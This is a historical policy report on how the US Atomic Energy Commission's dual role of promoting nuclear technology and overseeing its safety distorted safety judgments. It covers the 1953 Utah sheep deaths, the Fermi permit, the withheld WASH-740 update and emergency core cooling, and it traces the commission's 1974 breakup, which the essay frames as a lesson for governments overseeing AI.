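# Separating Promotion from Safety Oversight in Government Nuclear Programs, and the Lessons for AI

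## Why might a government agency judge its own hazardous program badly?

Governments run some hazardous programs themselves. The United States makes its nuclear weapons in plants that the federal government owns and private contractors mostly operate. For nearly three decades, a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), made the weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and judged the safety of both. In this report, promotion means the duty to develop, produce, fund or encourage a technology, including nuclear weapons. Safety oversight means judging whether a program is safe enough, even if the overseer cannot give orders. Self-regulation means that the agency running a program also sets and enforces its safety rules. Congress tried to separate promotion from safety oversight in 1974 for civilian reactors and in 1988 for the weapons plants. Governments that both promote artificial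 intelligence and judge its safety now face a similar choice.

A dispute over dead sheep shows what can go wrong when one agency both promotes a program and oversees its safety. Between March 17 and June 4, 1953, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set off eleven nuclear explosions in the open air at its Nevada test site. Fallout drifted over land where 11,710 sheep were grazing, and that spring and summer 1,420 lambing ewes and 2,970 new lambs died. *Downwind in Utah* (Kichas, 2015), an account from the Utah State Archives, reports that the first veterinarians to investigate named radiation as a likely cause, and that the AEC classified their reports. The agency then organized a second investigation by people with closer ties to it, who considered only malnutrition and had no contact with the first group. A county agricultural agent later recalled the AEC's chief of biology and medicine saying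 that the agency could not risk the precedent of paying the ranchers. In January 1954 the AEC announced that fallout had played no part in the deaths.

The ranchers sued and lost. At the 1956 trial their lawyer said that the AEC had pressured its own witnesses. The judge, A. Sherman Christensen, doubted this because the scientists knew that fallout that could kill sheep would also endanger the people living nearby. He asked whether he was really to believe that they were not giving their honest opinion, and the lawyer said yes. Twenty-six years later the judge changed his mind. Christensen (1982), in *Bulloch v. United States*, found that the government had withheld information about an experiment at Hanford, a weapons site in Washington State, in which ewes fed radioactive iodine bore lambs that were undersized, weak or dead, much like the Utah ones. He also found that an Army veterinarian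 helping the defense had sent one of the original investigators a "model" letter of retraction, which the investigator signed with minor changes.

An appeals court threw out that ruling. *Bulloch v. United States* (Seth, 1985) held that the ranchers had had access to all the data in 1956, that it was not unusual for veterinarians to revise their views as experimental results came in, and that the Utah ewes lacked the thyroid damage seen at Hanford. Two judges dissented, and the Supreme Court left the reversal standing. So a cover-up was not proven, and the courts never settled on radiation as the cause. But the AEC had set off the bombs, measured the fallout, paid for the experiments and announced the conclusions, so ranchers had little reason to believe it even if it was right about the sheep.

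### The agencies

The AEC's duties later passed to other bodies, whose names recur.

- 1946: The Atomic Energy Act put the wartime bomb program under a new civilian agency, the AEC, and made the AEC responsible for safety as well as production.
- 1954: A second Atomic Energy Act let private companies own reactors. The AEC now had to encourage that industry and also license it. The weapons plants needed no license.
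- 1974–75: President Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC on October 11, 1974. As Wellock and Boyle (2025), in *Atomic Fission*, record, its two successors opened on January 19, 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over civilian safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took the weapons plants, and their safety with them.
- 1977: ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy (DOE), which still runs the weapons complex, today largely through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).
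- 1988: Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board ("the Board") to advise the Secretary of Energy on safety at the weapons plants. The Board cannot give orders.

### How promotion bends a safety judgment

At the 1956 trial, Christensen reasonably asked why competent people who know what is at stake would misjudge a danger. They might be lying, but an agency that promotes a program can misjudge its dangers even if everyone in it is honest.

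An agency may judge its own hazardous program badly because it can count what the program produces but not the accidents that careful managers prevent. Hanford, for example, produced 64 metric tons of plutonium over forty years, a figure that a manager can report to Congress. In *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a Library of Congress history written under an agreement with the Board, Offenhauer (2009) reports that witnesses told Congress in the late 1980s that production had been "the overriding measure of performance" at the weapons plants. Under that measure, a manager who shuts down a reactor for repairs loses output at once, while one who keeps it running will usually see no harm, because severe accidents are rare. Each year without an accident then looks like evidence that the risk was small all along.

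Safety upgrades also compete with production for the same budget, and the person who divides it is responsible for production. Between 1979 and 1987, Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), issued 21 reports on safety, health and the environment in the weapons complex. GAO repeatedly stressed the need for more independent oversight, because safety lost out to program goals in the budget process when the overseer was part of DOE. A Board employee later said that during the weapons buildup of the early 1980s, the plants concentrated on making components and put off maintenance, upgrades and the processing of scrap. This can happen without anyone deciding to be unsafe, because each postponement is small and has a good reason.

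Reporting lines also matter, because a safety engineer who works for the head of production has to bring bad news to the person it hurts most. In 1985 a review for the Secretary of Energy found that DOE's environment, safety and health staff were "widely perceived as having no clout" and that senior managers ignored them until a crisis came. A National Academy of Sciences panel found in 1987 that DOE also relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety concerns, partly because the contractors had the better technical staff. The sheep case involved a similar dependence on a smaller scale. Kichas notes that the investigator who signed the model letter relied heavily on AEC money for his animal hospital.

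Outsiders might catch all of this, but secrecy keeps them from seeing it. Some of that secrecy protects real secrets, such as the design of a bomb, but some does not. When the AEC took over from the Army in 1947, it learned of wartime experiments in which people were injected with plutonium. It decided to keep the experiments secret, and ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction*, a chapter from the federal inquiry into human radiation experiments, concludes that the reasons were evidently "not directly related to national security." A trial court later found that planners of the Nevada tests had chosen not to sample milk downwind for fear of alarming the public. That choice left the AEC, as well as the public, without the measurements, and an agency that avoids awkward data in this way ends up sincerely unaware of what the data would have shown.

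An agency that runs a hazardous program does not always judge it badly. The Navy's reactor program had to both produce engines for warships and keep them safe, and under Admiral Hyman Rickover it became the model that civilian plants later tried to copy.

### Why a government program is harder to check than a company

The best evidence from ordinary pollution law suggests that government agencies are less safe operators than companies, even though they have no profit motive to skimp on safety. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2015) compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities under the US Clean Air Act and Safe Drinking Water Act. The government-owned facilities broke the rules significantly more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them for it.

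Konisky and Teodoro explain this by the different incentives of firms and public agencies. A firm can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, whereas a public manager has to get the money from politicians. The public manager also has less to lose by breaking the rules. The public that the regulator serves ends up paying any fine on an agency, and a regulator can rarely close one. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, could hardly shut down the Navy. Agencies also have allies in the legislature. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over its Tellico Dam, it got Congress to exempt the dam. The political scientists Wilson and Rachal had raised the problem in 1977, in National Affairs' *Can the government regulate itself?*, and concluded, "Large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible."

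These findings may not fully carry over to nuclear weapons, since a town waterworks is very different from a plutonium plant. Konisky also cautioned against simple conclusions in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). But the theory assumes that the regulator knows exactly who is complying. That assumption fails in a secret program, which probably makes the problem worse.

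A weapons program also escapes several checks that apply to private reactor owners, who need a license. Licensing pushed the AEC to write down clear standards, and it gave local people a right to hearings and a way to go to court. The weapons plants worked under internal orders, which the agency could change without telling anyone. A weapons program can tell an inspector that the facts are classified, which a private company cannot do.

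Lawsuits also threaten a government agency less than a private company. Nearly 1,200 people sued the government over some 500 deaths and injuries that they blamed on fallout from the Nevada tests. The trial court tried 24 sample claims and found for the plaintiffs on nine. In *Allen v. United States* (Logan, 1987), the appeals court reversed all nine judgments without deciding whether fallout had caused the cancers. The statute that lets citizens sue the federal government for negligence exempts "discretionary" acts, meaning those that involve policy judgment. Congress had told the AEC to protect health but left the method to the agency, so the AEC's safety plans were policy judgments and immune, even if negligent. The plaintiffs could not name any step required by the plans that staff had skipped. The court agreed that the government could "probably" have made better plans and conceded that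 a private party might have had to pay for the same injuries.

An agency has an incentive to write loose safety rules, because if it follows them it is better protected from lawsuits than an agency that writes strict rules and sometimes falls short. Congress set up a compensation fund for fallout victims in 1990, decades after the nuclear tests.

### Three remedies

The mildest remedy is an internal safety office. Its staff hold the right clearances, know the plants, and can object to a design before construction starts, but they cannot overrule the boss they share with the producers. DOE set up the Office of Health, Safety and Security in 2006. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008) describes it as the only DOE safety office meant to be independent of the program offices, in a department with more than 200 "high-hazard" nuclear facilities. GAO measured it against five requirements, which the House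 Committee on Energy and Commerce listed in a news release: independence, technical expertise, the ability to perform reviews and make others act on the findings, enforcement authority, and public access. The office did not fully meet them, and it had no staff stationed at the sites. The environmental group Bellona (2008) reported GAO's view that DOE treated the office as secondary to the program offices and that the office's penalties had not stopped some safety problems from recurring.

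An outside adviser does not work for the producers, so it can investigate and say in public what an employee might not dare to say in a meeting, but it cannot make anyone act. The AEC had several expert panels and was free to ignore them all. In 1948 one warned that the agency's way of disposing of waste, if continued for decades, "presents the gravest of problems," and the AEC had no duty even to reply. Forty years later, members of Congress who wanted real oversight of the weapons plants were still complaining of "toothless" advisory bodies. The Board they got is also advisory but has more power, since the Secretary of Energy must answer its formal recommendations by a deadline. The Secretary may still reject them, so the Board's influence, like that of any adviser, depends on its reputation and on whether Congress and the press are paying attention.

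An outside regulator can license work, order changes, impose fines, or stop the work, as the NRC can with civilian reactors. These powers are less effective against a government body, for the reasons Konisky and Teodoro give. They also bring delay and expense, which officials in the 1980s feared would lead to "unilateral disarmament" if the weapons plants had a strict regulator.

A regulator can also drift towards serving the interests of those it regulates, which scholars call regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation "as a rule" benefits the regulated industry. Coglianese, reviewing Stigler's influence, thinks this exaggerates the power of business, and adds that Stigler's evidence did not rule out the rival view that regulators serve the public. Capture is therefore a risk, but not inevitable. The AEC's problem was different, because Congress itself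 had made promotion one of the agency's duties. Splitting an agency removes the built-in conflict between promotion and safety, but the new regulator can still be captured.

Separation, independence and power are distinct qualities in an oversight body. Separation means that someone other than the people running the program is responsible for safety. Independence depends on who appoints and pays the overseers and where they get their information. Power is what they can compel. A government can grant one and withhold the others. In 1987 the Secretary of Energy set up a committee of fifteen nuclear safety experts, most of them from outside DOE. The committee was separate from the program, but the Secretary had picked its members, and a later Secretary phased it out once the Board was running. The Board is separate and more independent than the committee was, but it has no power to give orders.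 DOE's internal office could penalize contractors, but it remained part of the department that needed those contractors' output.

A regulator needs independent information as well as authority, and this need is easy to overlook. Even if a regulator with full authority to stop the Nevada tests had investigated the sheep deaths in 1953, it would still have depended on fallout readings that the AEC itself had taken that spring.

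## How did promotion affect the Atomic Energy Commission's safety decisions?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 left the AEC's five commissioners in charge of weapons, promotion and reactor licensing. Walker (1992) writes in *Containing the Atom* that the agency put most of its attention and money into weapons and promotion.

The AEC at first combined promotion and regulation in one office. From 1955, the Division of Civilian Application, under Harold Price, both encouraged companies to build reactors and reviewed their applications. When Congress began to ask in 1956 whether regulation belonged in a separate agency, Price and the AEC's general counsel, William Mitchell, argued that it did not. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker 1984), they thought that good engineers would not want to join an agency that only regulated, and that regulators cut off from the AEC's laboratories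 would lose daily contact with the people who understood reactors best. They also thought that one body had to weigh safety against the benefits of a new source of energy, a view that made promotion a proper part of judging safety.

In December 1957 the AEC moved development work out of Price's office, but he still reported to the general manager, who also supervised reactor development. In early 1961 Commissioner Loren Olson proposed a director of regulation who would answer only to the commissioners, because he thought it unwise for officials with promotional duties to supervise the regulators. The general manager, A. R. Luedecke, objected that the change would duplicate staff and burden the commissioners with coordination. The commissioners approved it anyway, partly because they feared that Congress might otherwise impose something worse, and in March 1961 Price became the first director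 of regulation.

After this internal separation, the regulatory staff no longer reported to an official who also had to promote reactors, but the commissioners were still responsible for both promotion and safety. Price's staff also had no research program of its own, so it depended on the AEC's development side and the companies it regulated for much of what it knew about reactors.

### The Fermi permit

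In January 1956 a group of utilities and manufacturers led by the president of Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. They planned to name it after the physicist Enrico Fermi. It was a fast breeder, a type that turns ordinary uranium into plutonium at least as fast as it uses its fuel. Liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it touches air or water, would cool the reactor.

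Nobody had run a fast breeder near that size. The AEC had a small experimental one in Idaho, and its core had partly melted on November 29, 1955, in a two-second accident during a test that the scientists knew was risky. Experiments had also shown that, under some conditions, the Idaho reactor's chain reaction sped up as the core got hotter. Designers want the reaction to slow down as the core heats up, because the reactor then partly controls itself.

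The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of outside experts, reported on the Fermi reactor on June 6, 1956. The committee knew of no facts showing that the reactor would be unsafe, but it had too little information to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site "without public hazard." It asked for a long list of experiments, many of which the AEC would have to do, and doubted that the results would arrive before the company's planned start in 1959 or 1960. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor who had led the detailed review, was most troubled by the lack of a prototype. He wrote that new reactors always bring surprises, and that many of these can be "matters of apparently trivial detail."

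Three weeks later the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, defended the agency before a House subcommittee whose chairman thought private industry was building reactors too slowly. To show that industry was making progress, Strauss said that the company would break ground on August 8 and that he intended to be there. The AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit.

The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the experts' conclusions to the same subcommittee. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose senators and representatives oversaw the AEC, then asked for the full letter. The commissioners sent it but asked the committee to keep it confidential, and the committee sent it back. The AEC also refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy, although Price had already given one to the company.

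Price's staff agreed with the experts about what was still unknown, but they were more hopeful that the company and the AEC could find the answers during construction. They recommended a construction permit, with a separate safety decision before the reactor could run. On August 1 the commissioners approved the permit three to one, with Murray against. Harold Vance, who voted yes, said that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit until it was satisfied on safety, but that waiting for that assurance "might delay a very important program."

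Vance's remark is strong evidence that promotion affected the decision, because he gave the needs of the program as a reason to depart from the usual standard. But the commissioners had a reasonable defense. The permit did not allow anyone to start the reactor, and the chairman of the Safeguards Committee, Rogers McCullough, told its members a week later that he did not think the AEC had gone against their advice. Brooks had written that the experts should be as cautious as possible and leave the commissioners to decide what chance of an accident to accept, considering the national importance of the program. The commissioners did decide this, but they had a conflict of interest because the law also gave them the job of getting reactors built.

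Three labor unions challenged the permit, partly because they, like their Democratic allies in Congress, wanted the government to build power reactors itself. In June 1961 the Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the AEC could wait to make a definitive safety finding until it licensed the reactor to operate. Justice William O. Douglas wrote in dissent that once a company has spent millions on a plant, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant." This problem can affect any regulator that approves a project in two steps, but it is worse for one that also wants the project to succeed.

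In 1957, before the Court acted, Congress required the Safeguards Committee to review every power reactor application and publish its advice, and required the AEC to hold a public hearing on each one. The AEC disliked these rules but accepted them because they came in the same bill as an insurance program the industry badly wanted.

The Fermi reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966 a piece of zirconium that the designers had added late as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of sodium. Some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt. The accident was caused by the kind of trivial detail Brooks had worried about.

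### WASH-740 and its unpublished update

The insurance program also led the AEC to estimate how bad a reactor accident could be. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a large plant in Illinois unless the government helped cover the cost of a disaster. Senator Clinton Anderson, the insurance bill's sponsor, asked the AEC what such a disaster might cost, and the AEC assigned the estimate to Brookhaven National Laboratory. Brookhaven's March 1957 report became known by its document number, WASH-740.

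The Brookhaven scientists imagined a reactor of 100 to 200 electrical megawatts, about thirty miles from a large city. In the worst of the three accidents they considered, half of the radioactive material in the core escaped into the air. Such an accident would kill between zero and 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000, and cause between $500,000 and $7 billion of damage, depending mostly on the weather.

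There was much less evidence about the probability of an accident. Some experts refused to guess. Others put the chance of a large release at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, numbers that the report said had "no demonstrable basis in fact." The report used the most pessimistic guess and assumed one hundred reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident. That works out to one accident every thousand years, or an average of three deaths a year. The report put the risk to any one person at about one in fifty million a year, compared with about one in 5,000 for dying in a car accident. The comparison does not reflect that, under these assumptions, a single reactor accident would kill 3,000 people at once.

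The 1957 Brookhaven study is poor evidence of bias. The AEC asked capable scientists how bad a reactor accident could be and gave Congress their answer, with the uncertainties stated. The answer also helped the AEC, because the prospect of a huge disaster was the best argument for government insurance. The AEC had wanted unlimited cover, but the resulting law, the Price-Anderson Act, provided $500 million of government cover on top of $60 million from private insurers. The total was less than a tenth of the damage in the study's worst case.

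In 1964, as the AEC prepared to ask for an extension of the insurance law, Representative Chet Holifield casually asked it to revise the study, and it agreed. Brookhaven again did the technical work, and Clifford Beck, Price's deputy, led a steering committee of AEC officials. Walker found that some of these officials expected more reassuring results because engineers had learned a lot in the seven years since the original study.

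But reactors had grown, so Brookhaven now assumed a plant of 1,000 electrical megawatts, at least five times the size of the earlier one. A larger core holds more radioactive material. An accident could spread radioactivity over an area the size of Pennsylvania if the core melted, the safety systems failed and the containment building had a large hole. One estimate reached 45,000 deaths, but Brookhaven soon decided to leave out casualties because the numbers were so doubtful and inflammatory. It estimated the damage at $17 billion.

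Beck hoped that a low probability of catastrophe would make these figures less alarming, so he hired the Planning Research Corporation to estimate it. From about 1,500 reactor-years of American experience without a catastrophe, the firm could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of one was no higher than one in 500 per reactor per year. By a standard statistical rule, if something has never happened in *n* years of observation, the 95 percent upper limit on its yearly rate is about 3/*n*, and 3/1,500 is one in 500. The true risk might have been far smaller, but the record was too short to show that.

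Alarming results would help the opponents of nuclear power, especially the coal industry. But if the AEC assumed that the safety systems worked, the damage would look so small that Congress might ask why the nuclear industry still needed government insurance. An official in the Division of Reactor Development, which promoted civilian reactors, suggested changing the study's assumptions to cover milder accidents. Beck shared the drafts with a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade group, and its chairman suggested sending Congress only a brief statement.

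One commissioner, John Palfrey, wanted to publish. He pointed out to his colleagues that they were considering reactors in cities while asking Congress to insure the companies that built them. In effect, he said, they were calling the risk "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the manufacturers to bear.

Palfrey lost the argument and then went along with the others. On June 18, 1965, Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman since 1961, sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter saying that accidents had become less likely but that the damage could be "substantially more" than the 1957 study had shown. He gave no figures. Commissioner James Ramey persuaded the editors of a trade magazine not to write about the new study. When David Pesonen, a California activist, asked for a copy, Palfrey told him that no new report existed or was planned. Congress extended the insurance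 law for ten years. The AEC released the drafts of the new study only in 1973, when critics were ready to sue for them.

This is the clearest case of bias among the four. Officials had real scientific doubts about the numbers, but they could have published the numbers with those doubts, as Brookhaven had done in 1957. Their other reasons for withholding them concerned public reaction and the growth of the industry. Walker concludes that the AEC's commitment to nuclear development "compromised the integrity of its regulatory program." He also thinks that the secrecy didn't deprive reactor scientists of any vital insight, since the update mostly confirmed that a big reactor can do more harm than a small one. The secrecy did more harm to the public and most of Congress, who were deciding whether to accept big reactors.

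### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

By 1970 opponents of nuclear plants also worried about harms other than radiation. Large reactors discharge a great deal of warm water, which can harm fish, and the AEC had long held that it had no authority over these discharges. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect that January, required every federal agency to weigh the environmental effects of its major decisions.

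The AEC applied the new law narrowly. Its licensing boards did not have to consider environmental questions unless someone raised them at a hearing. Nobody could raise environmental questions unrelated to radiation at hearings announced before March 4, 1971, more than a year after the law took effect. If another agency had certified that a plant met water standards, the AEC would not investigate further.

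Opponents of two reactors at Calvert Cliffs, on Maryland's Chesapeake Bay, sued the AEC, and on July 23, 1971, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for them on every main point. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the AEC's reading of the law "makes a mockery of the Act." He thought the agency had delayed because it feared a national power shortage, and he reminded it that protecting the environment was now as much its duty as promoting the industry.

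This dispute was about warm water and legal duties rather than accidents, so the Safeguards Committee's advice was not at issue. The dispute is also only moderate evidence of bias, because an agency with no industry to promote might still resist a law that gave it a large new job. The Federal Power Commission, which did not develop reactors, lost a similar case in 1972. But the AEC's reason for delay, that environmental reviews would hold up power plants, is what one would expect from a promoter.

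The AEC did not appeal. Its next chairman, James Schlesinger, told industry leaders that autumn that the agency's job was to serve the public, not to solve the industry's problems. Licensing slowed for many months while the staff wrote the environmental reviews that the agency had tried to avoid.

### Emergency core cooling

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. The chain reaction stops within seconds, but the radioactive material it leaves in the fuel keeps decaying, at first giving off about 6 or 7 percent as much heat as the reactor produces at full power. In a plant of 1,000 electrical megawatts, that is about 200 megawatts of heat. Water normally carries this heat away, but if a large pipe breaks, the water rushes out as steam and the fuel starts to overheat.

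An emergency core cooling system is a separate set of pumps, tanks and pipes that sprays or floods the core with new water after such a break. It has to work quickly because the fuel sits in thin tubes of zirconium alloy, and very hot zirconium reacts with steam. The reaction releases more heat, produces hydrogen that can burn or explode, and makes the tubes brittle. If the tubes shatter and the core collapses into a heap, water may no longer flow through it.

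For years the AEC had assumed that even if a core melted, the containment building would keep the radioactivity in. By 1966 its experts thought molten fuel might break through the containment in the largest new reactors. Protecting the public now depended on keeping the core from melting, but the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown had not been tested in a real reactor accident.

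The Safeguards Committee pressed for action, and in October 1966 the AEC set up a task force under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Six of its members came from industry and five from laboratories and institutes that the AEC funded. Ergen warned the Safeguards Committee that such a group might be too optimistic. In its October 1967 report, the task force admitted that containment might fail after a meltdown but said the existing cooling systems deserved "sufficient reliance." Ergen and a minority of members had considered dissenting because they thought many of the conclusions were judgments, not established facts.

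The AEC published the report but did not want people to notice it. It announced in a press release that the task force had finished its work, but did not mention the findings. Price's regulatory staff thought the task force had been too optimistic and told the Safeguards Committee that the existing tests were inadequate. The committee was also disappointed, and in February 1968 it again asked for a "vigorous" research program. The AEC still kept issuing construction permits, because the staff believed its requirements were cautious enough to rely on while it waited for the tests.

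The Division of Reactor Development and Technology, the renamed promotional office that had tried to soften the WASH-740 update, was responsible for those tests. For the most important ones, researchers planned to build a small reactor in Idaho, deliberately drain its cooling water and see whether the emergency system saved the core. In 1967 they expected to run the first tests with nuclear fuel between May and December 1971. The division's head, Milton Shaw, cared far more about developing a new breeder reactor. He thought the ordinary water-cooled reactor was a mature product and that its remaining problems were mainly the manufacturers' responsibility. The Idaho project fell years behind schedule.

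In small-scale experiments in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971, researchers heated a miniature core with electricity, simulated a broken pipe and turned on the emergency cooling water. Most of the water blew out through the break. The model was crude, and engineers disagreed about whether a full-size reactor would behave the same way. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules that required reactor owners to show, by computer calculation, that the fuel tubes would stay below 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit during such an accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the rules as baseless, and the AEC opened hearings on them in January 1972.

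Some of the most damaging testimony against the AEC's rules came from its own experts. Before the AEC adopted the rules, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar of the regulatory staff had warned their superiors that computer models could not predict the cooling systems' performance well enough to be a basis for licensing reactors. They repeated their doubts at the hearings. Philip Rittenhouse, a researcher at Oak Ridge, testified that hot fuel tubes could swell and burst, narrowing the gaps that the emergency water had to pass through. A manager from the Idaho laboratory said that Shaw's division had held back safety reports, apparently to avoid questions from the public.

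Any agency would have found the technical dispute hard to settle. The computer models had to simulate boiling water, steam and buckling metal during a violent event that lasted only minutes, and engineers had no full-scale test data to check them against. Reasonable people could disagree, from the same tests, about how much margin was enough. When the Idaho reactor finally ran its first nuclear test in December 1978, the fuel stayed cooler than the models had predicted. The AEC's confidence in emergency cooling was therefore defensible, and the agency may have been closer to the truth than its critics on the central engineering question.

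But the AEC did not know that in 1971. It was licensing reactors while relying on an experiment that its own promotional division had allowed to fall behind schedule, and the regulators who needed the results could not order the work or pay for it. The AEC's dual role affected the evidence itself, which is harder to see than a biased vote and probably more harmful. The AEC seems to have accepted part of this criticism. In 1973 its chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division, and Shaw resigned. That December the AEC lowered the temperature limit to 2,200 degrees and added limits on how much of the fuel tubes could react with steam.

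### Could officials have done better?

The strength of the case against the AEC depends on how much its officials could have known. In *Controlling the Atom*, Mazuzan and Walker describe officials trying to protect the public adequately without writing rules so rigid that they would stifle a new industry. The two historians worked for the NRC, the AEC's successor, but they still criticize the AEC, saying that its handling of the Fermi permit damaged confidence in its judgment on safety.

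There are good arguments in the AEC's defense. Nobody could write detailed standards for reactors that existed only on paper, and even the experts on the Safeguards Committee disagreed. Brooks was about 95 percent confident that the Fermi experiments would settle the main questions, while other members were as low as 50 percent. The AEC also didn't approve everything to help the industry. It rejected plans for reactors at Bodega Head and Malibu in California because of earthquake risks, and utilities regularly complained that it was too cautious.

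The AEC's critics in Congress also promoted nuclear power. Anderson wanted open hearings partly because he thought public trust would help the industry grow faster, and the subcommittee that questioned Strauss in 1956 was angry that there were too few reactors. Much of the pressure to build came from outside the AEC, so an independent regulator would have felt it too.

Uncertainty explains the commission's secrecy less well than it can explain why honest officials approved the Fermi permit or trusted a cooling system they had not tested. Officials who were only making hard judgments under uncertainty would have had no reason to hide doubts more often than good news. Yet in 1956 they tried to keep the Safeguards Committee's letter confidential, in 1965 they denied that the new accident study existed, and in 1967 they issued a press release that left out everything alarming in the Ergen report.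 Each time, they withheld information that would have made reactors harder to build.

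## Why was the Atomic Energy Commission abolished in 1974, and what did the law separate?

By 1974, according to NRC's *Our History*, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that one agency should promote it and another should regulate it. The NRC (2014) quotes a congressman who thought the AEC was "falling apart." The complaint about the AEC's double role was nearly twenty years old by then, so it alone does not explain why the reform passed when it did. The AEC had answered earlier criticism with the internal moves of 1957 and 1961, and in 1963 it put its regulators in a separate location, but the same five commissioners stayed in charge of everything.

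### Schlesinger as referee

James Schlesinger, an economist from the White House budget office, became the AEC's chairman in August 1971, a few weeks after the agency lost the Calvert Cliffs case. In a speech to industry leaders that autumn, he said the AEC should act as a referee. Science News' *AEC to Nuclear Industry* (1971) summarized the rest of his message in its headline as "We're No Longer Your Protector."

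The budget suggests that Schlesinger meant it. The AEC spent $16 million on regulating civilian nuclear power in fiscal year 1971 and $45 million in 1973, and regulation's share of the combined budget for developing and regulating reactors rose from 6.9 percent to 13.4 percent. But a regulator shouldn't also develop the technology it regulates, and the AEC still did. Schlesinger could change how the commissioners behaved, but under the law they still had to promote the industry, and another chairman could have reversed his changes. He left in early 1973 to run the Central Intelligence Agency.

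Under Schlesinger, the AEC's laboratories also began working on solar and geothermal energy, coal gasification and better power lines. This work, which was unrelated to safety, made the AEC an obvious starting point for anyone who wanted a single energy research agency.

### The energy crisis

President Nixon wanted such an agency, although not at first. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on its version of the bill, traces how his plans changed. In March 1971 he proposed a huge Department of Natural Resources, which would have taken over policy and funding for the AEC's research and development. The AEC would otherwise have continued as before, with its regulators still inside it. Congress never acted on the plan.

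In June 1973 Nixon again asked for the big department, but he also proposed merging the AEC's research and weapons work with most other federal energy research in a new agency, the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). A separate commission would take over the AEC's licensing work. After Arab oil producers cut off shipments to the United States, Nixon asked Congress on national television on November 7 to take up ERDA by itself, because the fight over the big department was delaying it. He said the country needed "unified direction" to become self-sufficient in energy.

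The White House's first bill shows that it had given the regulator little thought. The bill would have renamed what remained of the AEC the Nuclear Energy Commission, left the regulatory staff organized as they were, and transferred the sitting AEC commissioners without a new Senate vote. When Ford's budget office sent him the final bill to sign, it listed the bill's purposes in a memorandum included in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974). Consolidating energy research came first, and separating promotion from safety came second, as "a reform long sought by many groups."

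The oil crisis probably provided the urgency and the legislation needed to break up the AEC, while distrust of the agency determined what happened to its regulators. Distrust alone had led only to internal reorganizations since 1956. In 1971, the White House was willing to leave the regulators where they were, which could suggest that their later separation was a byproduct of the oil crisis. But distrust had also grown much greater by 1973, after the Calvert Cliffs ruling and the hearings on emergency core cooling. The White House could have tried to move the regulators into ERDA with the rest of the AEC's staff, but it didn't, and the AEC itself asked for a legal separation that year.

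The growth of nuclear power also made it harder to defend keeping promotion and regulation in one agency. The United States had 43 reactors in mid-1974, producing 6 percent of its electricity, and the Senate committee relied on forecasts of 1,000 reactors producing 60 percent by 2000. (In 2000 the country actually had about a hundred reactors producing a fifth of its electricity.) The committee called the AEC's regulatory side, which had 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 employees, "weak and undernourished." Its regulators had a single laboratory worth less than $5 million, while the agency's technical facilities were worth $9.7 billion in all.

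### Who objected?

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy might have been expected to resist breaking up the AEC. According to Walker, the committee was unusually powerful. It was the only joint committee that could consider bills and recommend them for passage, both chambers sent it every bill on atomic energy, and the AEC had to keep it informed of everything the agency did. It was also the AEC's only oversight committee, and Congress usually accepted its judgment. The breakup would leave it overseeing two agencies, one of which would also work on coal and solar energy, subjects that belonged to other committees.

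But the bill reorganized the executive branch, so it went to the House and Senate Government Operations committees. Chet Holifield, whose casual request had led to the unpublished WASH-740 update, chaired the House committee and sponsored the House bill. He was a strong supporter of nuclear power, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) still listed him as a member that August.

Supporters of nuclear power had good reasons to back the split. Reactor development would move to ERDA, a large and well-funded agency; the White House had asked for $473 million for the new breeder reactor in fiscal year 1975 alone. Licenses from a regulator that the public trusted might also be harder to attack. The Senate committee similarly warned that a serious accident or theft of nuclear material could be catastrophic for the industry as well as for the country.

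By this stage few people were defending the AEC's double role, and the AEC recommended its own abolition. The Senate committee approved the bill ten to nothing in May 1974, and none of the fourteen agencies the White House consulted in October objected.

The strongest objections concerned ERDA. Environmental groups told the Senate committee that an energy agency built from the AEC would favor nuclear power. They had reason to worry, since about 90 percent of ERDA's planned budget and 84 percent of its permanent staff would come from the AEC. The committee responded by requiring top officials to know about more than one kind of energy and by proposing a minimum share of the budget for each civilian program. The same groups also wanted a stronger regulator, and the committee made larger changes to that part of the White House bill.

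Price and Mitchell had argued against separation in 1956, citing expertise and the need to balance safety against the benefits of nuclear power. The 1974 law partly addressed the need for balance by leaving ERDA, the White House and Congress to decide how much nuclear power was worth pursuing, and the regulator to decide whether a particular plant was safe enough. The concern about expertise was harder to address, and it shaped much of the law.

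### How the law divided the AEC

The House of Representatives' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the conference report that reconciled the House and Senate bills, contains the final text. In section 2(c), Congress found it in the public interest to separate the AEC's "licensing and related regulatory functions" from its other functions, and added that each side should have adequate technical resources. Section 104(a) abolished the AEC.

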